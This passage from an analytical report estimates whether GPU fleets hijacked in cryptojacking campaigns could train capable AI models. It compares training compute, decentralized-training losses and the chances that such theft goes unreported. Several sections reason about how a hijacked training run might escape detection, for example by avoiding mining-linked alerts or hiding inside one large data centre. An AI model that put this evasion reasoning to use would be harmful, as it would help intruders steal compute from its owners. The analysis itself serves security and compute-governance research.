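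Hijacked fleets have reached or come close to the European Commission's mark of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Parks had nearly four times that much compute on the central estimate. Even on the low estimate of 400 A6000s for 39 days, the first ShadowRay campaign came close, and it would have passed 10^23 FLOP if the intruders had held the GPUs for another eight days.

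## Could hijacked GPUs work together on one training run?

Hijacked GPUs could work together on a training run, but a fleet scattered among hundreds of owners would lose much of its computing power to slow connections and constant turnover of machines. It might do only as much training as a single data centre with 5% to 50% of its nominal FLOP. An intact cluster captured from one owner would lose less, but the largest one on record had at most about 150 A100s.

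The best evidence comes from projects that trained models over the internet with the participants' consent. The largest, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute used in the smallest frontier run.

### Why training needs constant communication

Mining is easy to divide because each guess is independent, so a machine that drops out costs the miner only its own guesses.

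In training, each update to the model builds on the one before. The developer divides a batch of text among the GPUs, and each GPU uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list of changes to make to the model's parameters. The GPUs then average their gradients, apply the same change and start the next batch. The chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

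Memory is another constraint. The parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit format, but training it the usual way takes about 160, because the GPUs also store gradients and running averages. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes and an A100 at most 80. Developers therefore split such a model among several GPUs, which have to pass intermediate results to one another for every batch.

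The GPUs also have to stay synchronized, so one failure can stop all of them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could swap a faulty GPU for an identical one and resume from a saved copy of the model, but an intruder can't count on having a replacement.

### Sending one update for a 10-billion-parameter model

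A gradient contains one number for each parameter. In 32-bit format, the gradient for a 10-billion-parameter model is:

10 billion × 32 bits = 320 gigabits (40 gigabytes)

Sending time depends on the connection. The table is based on an assumed run of 60,000 updates, the number in a recent run for a model of about this size.

| Connection | Speed | One update | 60,000 updates | 120 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
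| Between servers in an AI data centre | 400 gigabits per second | 0.8 seconds | 13 hours | 96 seconds |
| Server on the ordinary internet | 1 gigabit per second | 5.3 minutes | 222 days | 11 hours |
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 89 minutes | 10 years | 7 days |

These times cover only sending. Each machine also has to receive the averaged result, which can double the traffic.

Larger models make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home connections would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged full updates after every batch.

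The last column shows what happens if the machines exchange updates only once every 500 batches. This is the idea behind DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches. The sites then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight sites could match ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

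### What developers have trained over the internet

Three recent projects show how well such methods work in practice:

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in total | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, each with at least eight B200s; at least 70 overall | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
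| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at once, 330 overall, plus 44 run by the developer | 63% of a central H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, and the sites exchanged updates after every 100 batches. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about eight minutes.

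*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) cut the exchange of updates to 70 seconds for a model seven times as large. It compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146, mainly by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama on several other tests.

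The 94.5% is the share of time the GPUs spent computing, however slowly they ran, whereas the utilisation used for the FLOP totals is the share of peak speed they achieved. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, which took about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Each participant's eight B200s have a combined peak of about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so they achieved about 22% of peak speed once the exchanges are included. Pluralis-8B achieved 24%. Both are well below the 40% assumed for the hijacked fleets.

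Pluralis-8B is the closest match to a scattered fleet, because most of the outside machines had consumer graphics cards and anyone whose machine met the requirements could apply to join. Pluralis Research split the model into seven parts, so each machine only had to hold a few layers rather than a full copy. Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. When a large group left at once, the model's error rose briefly but fell back within a few thousand updates.

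That resilience depended partly on machines that Pluralis controlled. Only those machines held the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30% of the computing power, and they did all the parameter averaging. A fleet made up entirely of hijacked machines would have no such stable core.

In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round of averaging. It recovered after the faulty machines had gone.

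A long training run over the internet can still produce a weak model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, when Lidin and colleagues tested it. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among distant machines because the model's attempts at different problems don't depend on one another, so machines can work on them separately, much as miners do. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, and Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. But INTELLECT-2 started from a finished 32-billion-parameter model, so Prime Intellect didn't have to pretrain one over the internet.

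### How far internet training could scale

Epoch AI thinks slow connections probably won't prevent much larger runs, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic. It sees a shortage of participating hardware as the bigger obstacle. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Covenant-72B still took about a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

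Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as training GPT-4 took. This suggests how much hardware volunteers might offer a popular cause, but it doesn't show how well those machines could train one model, because protein simulations divide into separate jobs in a way that training doesn't.

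Adding sites also makes each FLOP less useful. When sites train alone for long periods, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute that a single data centre would need for the same result. The first ShadowRay campaign hijacked somewhere between 200 and 900 clusters, which would need 2.8 to 3.8 times as much as a single data centre.

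Google has since reported better results. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups of chips and found no meaningful loss of quality. But none of these projects averaged more than about 20 copies of a model at once, so the penalty for using hundreds of sites has to be extrapolated.

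### What changes when the owners have not agreed

Volunteers also leave without warning, but Google's work suggests that frequent departures are manageable. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which is more than two failures a minute. Their system kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. A hijacked fleet that lost all 2,000 of its GPUs over 39 days would lose only about two an hour.

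Google's failed chips came back, but once an owner removes an intruder from a machine, the intruder has to find another. A single takedown or clean-up can also remove a whole cluster at once.

Replacement machines take time to become useful. A machine joining Pluralis-8B first had to download its part of the model and then follow the run for 500 updates before it could contribute fully. At about 50 seconds per update, those 500 updates took about seven hours. An intruder who held a machine for 22 hours would lose about a third of that time to waiting. Two of the reverse shells in the second ShadowRay campaign lasted 42 days, and a seven-hour wait would take up less than 1% of that.

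Rival intruders would often cut short a hijacker's use of a machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the scripts that shut down other groups' miners on the Ray clusters also targeted any program using more than 25% of the CPU. A training program could easily exceed that while preparing data for the GPUs. A miner can restart after a shutdown with almost no loss, but a training program has to catch up with the other machines.

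Mixed hardware is less of a problem than it used to be. Google trained on two generations of its own chips in a single run, and Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines did ten times as much work as others. But each machine has to meet a minimum standard. Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. An A6000 or an A100 has enough memory, but a T4 has only 16 gigabytes. Covenant-72B required much more, at least eight B200s per participant, and few machines in the known hijackings are likely to have come close to that.

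A volunteer also expects the GPU to be busy, whereas the owner of a hijacked machine may want to use it. Training fills much of a GPU's memory, so the owner's jobs may run slowly or fail to start. If the intruder avoids this by using only part of each machine, the run takes longer, which gives the owner more time to notice.

If an intruder rents new machines through a stolen account, the account's owner may first notice from the bill. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, a machine with eight A100s adds $672 a day, or about $28,000 over 42 days. Mining would add the same amount, but a miner earns money from the first day, while a training run takes weeks or months to produce a good model.

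### An intact captured cluster

Slow connections and mixed hardware are less of a problem if an intruder takes over a whole cluster in one data centre, because its GPUs already have fast connections to each other and are often of the same type. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar distinction between companies that train across several of their own data centres and communities that train over the internet.

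The first kind of training loses very little speed. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, using roughly 1,500 GPUs in each, and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved with 3,072 GPUs in one place. Such training can also work without exceptionally fast connections between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A few captured clusters could therefore work together far more efficiently than the same number of GPUs scattered among hundreds of owners.

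Only some clusters have fast internal connections. Amazon gives its eight-A100 machines links of 400 gigabits per second, so a group rented through one stolen account could train together well if Amazon placed the machines close together. The thousand-node cluster in the second ShadowRay campaign consisted mostly of cheap machines, which probably had ordinary server connections.

Because a captured cluster has only one owner, the intruder loses every GPU at once if that owner notices. The intruder could still keep the work done so far by saving a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. The largest known captured cluster was also far too small for a frontier training run.

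### How much of the nominal FLOP might survive?

Evidence from legitimate runs gives a rough range for a fleet scattered across hundreds of sites. Each percentage below is the share left after one kind of loss.

| Cause of loss | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower utilisation | 55% | 95% | Pessimistic: Covenant-72B's 22% against the assumed 40%. Optimistic: exchanges are the only loss |
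| Less learning per FLOP | 27% | 67% | Epoch AI's penalty for 900 sites and for eight |
| Machines that are joining, evicted or out of step | 70% | 95% | Pessimistic: machines held for about a day. Optimistic: machines held for weeks |
| Machines with too little memory or too slow a connection | 50% | 90% | Judgement |
| Combined | 5% | 54% | Product of the rows above |

The result is an estimate of useful compute. A fleet could perform more FLOP than this estimate and still produce a worse model than a data centre would with the same number of FLOP.

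The pessimistic column probably counts some losses twice, because machines waiting for others also lower utilisation. The optimistic column assumes that the penalty for hundreds of sites is no worse than Epoch AI's figure for eight sites, which would require better methods or a run concentrated on a few large clusters. Both columns assume an intruder as skilled as the specialist teams behind these projects, and no known cryptojacking group has shown that ability.

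For an intact cluster with fast connections, 60% to 95% is a reasonable range. The main losses would come from interruptions, jobs the owner is still running, and any part of the cluster the intruder leaves alone to avoid attention.

Applying the range for scattered GPUs to the central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, leaves the equivalent of about 4 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between the compute used for Pluralis-8B and for Covenant-72B. On the extreme reading, in which the intruders held 9,300 H100s for seven months, the fleet would have to keep at least 15% of its nominal FLOP to match a 10^25 FLOP run in a data centre. Since 15% is within the range, poor connections and turnover would not rule out a frontier-scale run if the intruders had that much hardware.

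## Which capable models needed less compute than a frontier run?

Developers have built capable models with far less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled the best closed models when it came out in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used for the smallest frontier run. The central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign is about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's compute, which in theory is still enough to train a good small language model from scratch. Adapting an already released model can take thousands of times less compute, so even a small fleet with GPUs could do it.

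### A ladder from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP

| Model | Training FLOP | GPU-hours | Ability on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B (2026) | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1,200 on H100s (inferred) | Strong at competition mathematics, weak elsewhere |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 5.7 × 10^22 | 250,000, mostly on A100s (reported) | General-purpose language model |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 5.4 × 10^23 | 380,000 on H200s (inferred) | Ahead of models of its size at fixing software bugs |
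| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.79 million on H800s (reported) | Comparable to GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 million if on H100s (inferred) | Three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning |

The inferred GPU-hours assume 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. For K2-Horizon and the two DeepSeek models, the FLOP totals count 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and exclude post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text.

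In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a one-billion-parameter model built only for mathematics. They pretrained it on 48 H100s, which would take about a day at 40% utilisation. It scores 94.0% on AIME 2026, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, compared with 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model from November 2025. On problems from recent research papers, it scores 25%, compared with 57% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. Outside mathematics, it may mistake a request for a maths problem.

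Limite's compute total is low partly because Limite was trained to imitate other models, a method called distillation. It learned from 5.5 million solutions written by VibeThinker-3B, a model three times its size, and later from solutions by two larger Qwen models. The total excludes the compute that went into those models and into Limite's own reinforcement learning.

EngGPT2 is a useful comparison for hijacked fleets because its developers trained it mainly on A100s, the chip the ShadowRay 2.0 intruders were looking for. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), training cost about €500,000 and averaged 21% utilisation, about half the rate assumed in the fleet totals. The developers consider it a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, although training it took less compute than the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

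In late 2026, a model trained with about 3 × 10^22 FLOP may be small enough for a phone. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, used that much compute to train a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones, the smallest of six that the institute describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

The 3.7-billion-parameter model in the same family took about 18 times as much compute. It beats other small models by a wide margin on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It beats GPT-5.6 Terra, an older OpenAI model, on one test of using software tools, but is weaker at expert-level science.

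A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists compute estimates for 13 small open models, most of them above 10^23 FLOP. The estimates are 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP for SmolLM3-3B and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B took more compute than Olmo 3, which has four times as many parameters but took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion.

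Olmo 3 also has one of the clearest public records of training time and hardware. Its developers used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

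Training runs above 10^23 FLOP are common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that threshold by May 2025.

Of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the most compute to train, just short of the frontier range. It uses 49 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that the model's reasoning is three to six months behind the best closed models.

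A later DeepSeek model needed less than half as much compute to reach a similar level. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens with up to 16 billion active parameters, which takes about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version, before post-training, is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. DeepSeek also says the finished model matches closed frontier models on most benchmarks, though not on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. These are the company's own comparisons, and developers tend to choose tests that suit their models.

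### DeepSeek-V3 in full

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If it had used all its parameters on every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as much compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU time for each stage of training. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The company used 2,048 H800s and finished pretraining in less than two months.

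The GPU-hours also give the utilisation. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the pretraining figures imply:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 35%

That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, which the chip runs twice as fast, so utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 A100s would have needed about five months to do the same number of operations.

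V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. DeepSeek found it comparable overall to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it did worse on English factual questions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 also matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. The paper also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. However, the implied 35% utilisation is plausible, so the reported GPU-hours are at least consistent with the size of the model and its data.

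By 2026, a much better model than V3 could be trained with less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a successor to V3, on most benchmarks. With enough time to reason, the finished model is comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests.

The $5.6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Post-training would also have taken more than 5,000 GPU hours if V3 had not learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series.

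### Adapting a released model

An intruder can avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. Suppose they want an existing 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a particular style or do a narrow task, and have 100 million tokens of examples:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about 1/350,000 of the compute used for Qwen3-8B's original training. One machine with eight A100s could do this much computation in less than an hour and a half at 40% utilisation.

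Turning a base model into a good general assistant takes more compute. *mSFT* (2026) gives the compute for each stage of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Post-training ranged from 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter version to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. That was 0.3% to 0.5% of each model's total compute.

Teaching a model a new language can take even more compute. The SEA-LION project adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages by pretraining it on a further 200 billion tokens, then training it on examples of instructions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 76,000 GPU-hours for this, on a mixture of H100s and H200s. The further pretraining alone would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than it took to train EngGPT2 from scratch.

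Reinforcement learning has also increased the compute needed to adapt a model. Olmo 3's developers made Olmo 3.1 by continuing one reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the compute they had already used on the model.

MiniMax trained its reasoning model M1 with reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for three weeks. This took about 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Converting the hours into FLOP is difficult because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation in one part of their analysis and 1–10% in another. Together, these ranges imply a total between 9 × 10^21 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

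The $0.53 million excludes the cost of M1's base model and of further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so the further pretraining would take another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 11 times as much compute as the reinforcement learning.

The same caution applies to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. A price for R1's reinforcement learning therefore excludes the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train V3. An intruder who downloads V3 can build on that training without repeating it.

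Large models are still hard to adapt on scattered machines because they need so much memory. M1 has 456 billion parameters, which take up 912 gigabytes in 16-bit format, while eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Most of the known hijacked machines could only adapt much smaller models.

Hijackers also have little reason to train a general model from scratch when they can download a better one. Google has found intruders running an open-weight model in their victims' cloud accounts.

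### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a trend called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

They first used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta used the same methods for models of different sizes in a generation, so differences in ability show the effect of extra compute. Ability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

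Among the leading models, ability also rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. The researchers attribute this rise to better algorithms. The yearly saving is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly saving in training compute depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no saving to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold.

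Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of ability in late 2024. Two years later, the requirement at sixfold a year would be:

10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

| Saving per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100-hours at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 7.0 million |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 780,000 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 195,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^21 | 2,800 |

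At the central rate, 2,000 A100s could do the work in about 13 days. At the threefold rate, they would need about 52.

The calculation may be too optimistic for small runs. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contains evidence that it saves proportionally more at larger scales. Developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient through better algorithms, while those who stayed small gained only about as much from algorithms as from better hardware.

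*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the hardware available at a given price improves about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms improved only that quickly for small developers, the 2024 model would still take 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that, in the future, better algorithms may bring little benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them.

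Small models such as Limite may be only a partial exception to this, because their progress depends partly on larger models. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher model.

Intruders would also be limited to the improvements that developers publish. DeepSeek and a few others publish a great deal, so intruders may be less far behind than if every leading company kept its methods secret.

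### Where the hijacked fleets stand on the ladder

| Fleet | Central estimate (FLOP) | Enough on paper for | Too little for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | 8.4 × 10^23 | K2-Horizon 3.7B | Olmo 3 32B |
| Charles Parks (fraud) | 3.8 × 10^23 | SmolLM3-3B | K2-Horizon 3.7B |
| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster, one week | 9.8 × 10^21 | Limite 1B | K2-Horizon 0.9B |
| Amazon accounts, one attack, one day | 1.7 × 10^21 | Limite 1B, barely | K2-Horizon 0.9B |

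GPU-hours can be compared without assuming a utilisation rate. The central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign is about 1.9 million A100-hours, more than seven times what EngGPT2 took. Parks's bill would have bought about 854,000 A100-hours, more than three times what EngGPT2 took. Either amount would have been enough to train a general-purpose model if the GPUs could have worked together as well as those in a data centre.

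The ShadowRay machines almost certainly couldn't have. After the losses from training across scattered machines, the fleet would have had the equivalent of 4 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower figure is just enough to train K2-Horizon's phone model, and the higher is about twice what SmolLM3-3B took. Parks rented his machines from cloud providers and might have lost less.

The two smaller fleets may have had no GPUs, in which case they may not have been able to fine-tune even a small open-weight model. If they had the GPUs listed in the table, either fleet could have fine-tuned one many times.

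The first ShadowRay campaign also ended before any of these models existed. With the methods of early 2024, the same compute would have produced a weaker model. At the sixfold annual rate, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, which is more than GPT-4 used. At the threefold rate, it is equivalent to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A fleet the size of ShadowRay's would be more useful for training today, but how much more depends on whether small runs benefit as much as large ones from better methods.

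### Data, skill and failed attempts

Training data is easier to obtain than it used to be. The K2-Horizon developers have published 21.6 terabytes of it, along with their training code and partly trained versions of all six models. Downloading the data at 1 gigabit per second would take two days.

The Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million hours on AMD's MI250X chips to generate artificial training text, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The final training runs took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. The chips differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who copied only the final runs would be relying on a great deal of earlier computing.

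A training run can go wrong even with published code. While training their largest model, the K2-Horizon team went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the model's error. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 updates, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of computation. The large Ray cluster would have needed two weeks to do that much.

An automatic monitor checked the K2-Horizon run every 30 minutes and restarted it after serious jumps. It once restarted the run from the same saved copy more than 40 times, and training got past the problem only after a return to an older copy. The team had deliberately left such decisions to its engineers. An intruder would have to make similar judgements while machines were also dropping out of the fleet.

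Reinforcement learning can fail in other ways. The first two of Limite's three reinforcement-learning runs collapsed, and Prignano and colleagues had to go back to earlier versions of the model. The Olmo 3 developers lost at least a day of a five-day run to instability. DeepSeek had no rollbacks when it pretrained V3, but it had already trained V2 and used it to test much of V3's design.

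## Could a much larger hijacked fleet have gone unrecorded?

A hijacked fleet big enough for a frontier training run could have existed without appearing in any public report. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 0.02% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, so the supply of chips doesn't rule it out.

Hiding the theft would be harder. The stolen computing would be worth $16 million to $42 million. If the GPUs belonged to hundreds of owners, some would almost certainly notice, though they might tell nobody. An intruder would have a better chance of going unnoticed inside one very large data centre, where the training run could pass for an ordinary job.

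### Why the public record may be too small

Public reports cover only campaigns that someone has discovered. The two ShadowRay campaigns may have run for 7 and 14 months before Oligo Security described them, so a campaign that began months ago could still be unreported today.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident-response firm, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Mandiant found that victims first detected 52% of intrusions themselves and learned of 34% from outsiders. In the other 14%, the intruders announced themselves, often to demand a ransom, but someone stealing GPU time has no reason to reveal the intrusion.

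Hijackers who used GPUs for training might also avoid the alarms that catch miners. Some of the alerts that AWS lists for the November 2025 campaign are triggered when a machine contacts web addresses linked to cryptocurrency. Much of the evidence on the other known fleets also comes from mining programs, pools and wallets, which a training run would not need.

Victims seldom publish what they find, and AWS named no customers in its account of the campaign. Investigators also tend to see only part of a campaign. Flare traced 185 Docker servers to TeamPCP, but the group's own counter showed about 59,000 successful break-ins elsewhere.

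Government-backed intruders could stay hidden longer than criminals. Mandiant found that sophisticated espionage groups tried to stay in victims' networks as long as possible, partly by using devices the owners didn't monitor.

But a government that wants AI chips has other ways to get them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 200 times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. The wide range shows how poorly outsiders can measure hidden computing power. A hijacked fleet would probably be harder to hide than smuggled chips, though, because its GPUs have owners who may want them back, while the people who own smuggled chips want to keep them secret.

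### Why published numbers may be too large

Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit when an attack sounds large. In its account of the 2025 campaign, AWS also promotes its monitoring service, GuardDuty, as highly effective. This is a reason to check what each large number counts, though not to assume the technical details are wrong. For example, the figure of 100,000 for the miner counts downloads, not infections.

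Cloud providers also have a reason to understate some numbers, because a large total for hijacked accounts would be bad publicity even if the customers were at fault. AWS stressed that the intruders had used valid credentials and not exploited a weakness in its services.

Other figures are inflated because they count exposed machines as compromised. Some reports did this with the 230,000 exposed Ray servers, which included decoys. Cumulative counts, such as PoeLLM's 3,400 servers, similarly overstate fleet size.

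Overcounting makes known fleets look too large. A careful reader can often correct for that, though nobody can use the same reports to estimate a campaign missing from them. The known fleets were therefore probably smaller than the headline figures, but the largest hijacked fleet may not be among them.

### The 175,000 exposed Ollama servers

Internet scans give some idea of how much AI hardware intruders could easily reach. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 exposed servers running Ollama.

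That total accumulated over 293 days, and the researchers saw 36% of the servers only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity, so that figure is a better guide to how many servers an intruder could have used at once.

The study has no GPU counts. Most of the evidence points to modest hardware:

- **Model size:** The most common models had 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model formats observed used 4-bit compression. At 4 bits per parameter, these models take up 4 to 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card or in an ordinary computer's memory.
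- **Location:** Telecom networks, including home internet providers, hosted 56% of the servers under one classification and 32% under another. The largest cloud companies hosted 32%.

A small model can also run on a powerful GPU. Some servers may have several GPUs, and others may have none because Ollama can run on a CPU. The total is therefore not a count of GPUs.

Suppose that each of the 23,000 persistent servers had one GPU as fast as a T4:

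23,000 × (65 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day

An intruder who controlled all of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. But if only 5% to 50% of a scattered fleet's FLOP were useful, matching a 10^25 FLOP run in a data centre would take from 13 months to more than ten years.

Even this assumes the intruder could take over every server. An exposed Ollama server lets strangers run its models, but they would normally need another weakness to install a training program.

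SentinelLABS also identified about 5,000 highly capable servers that were online 87% of the time on average. For the group to supply 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about three-quarters of the servers would each need an H100, even ignoring losses from slow connections. That is unlikely given the models most Ollama users run, but nobody has published a hardware survey that would rule it out.

### How small a share of the world's chips is enough?

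Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million were in operation if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if it takes six.

The total is now much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents would have grown to more than 40 million by late 2026, though this is only a rough estimate.

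The largest data centres have grown quickly too. The site in New Carlisle held the record in March 2026, but Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, first. The table shows what share of several sites an intruder would need for 90 days:

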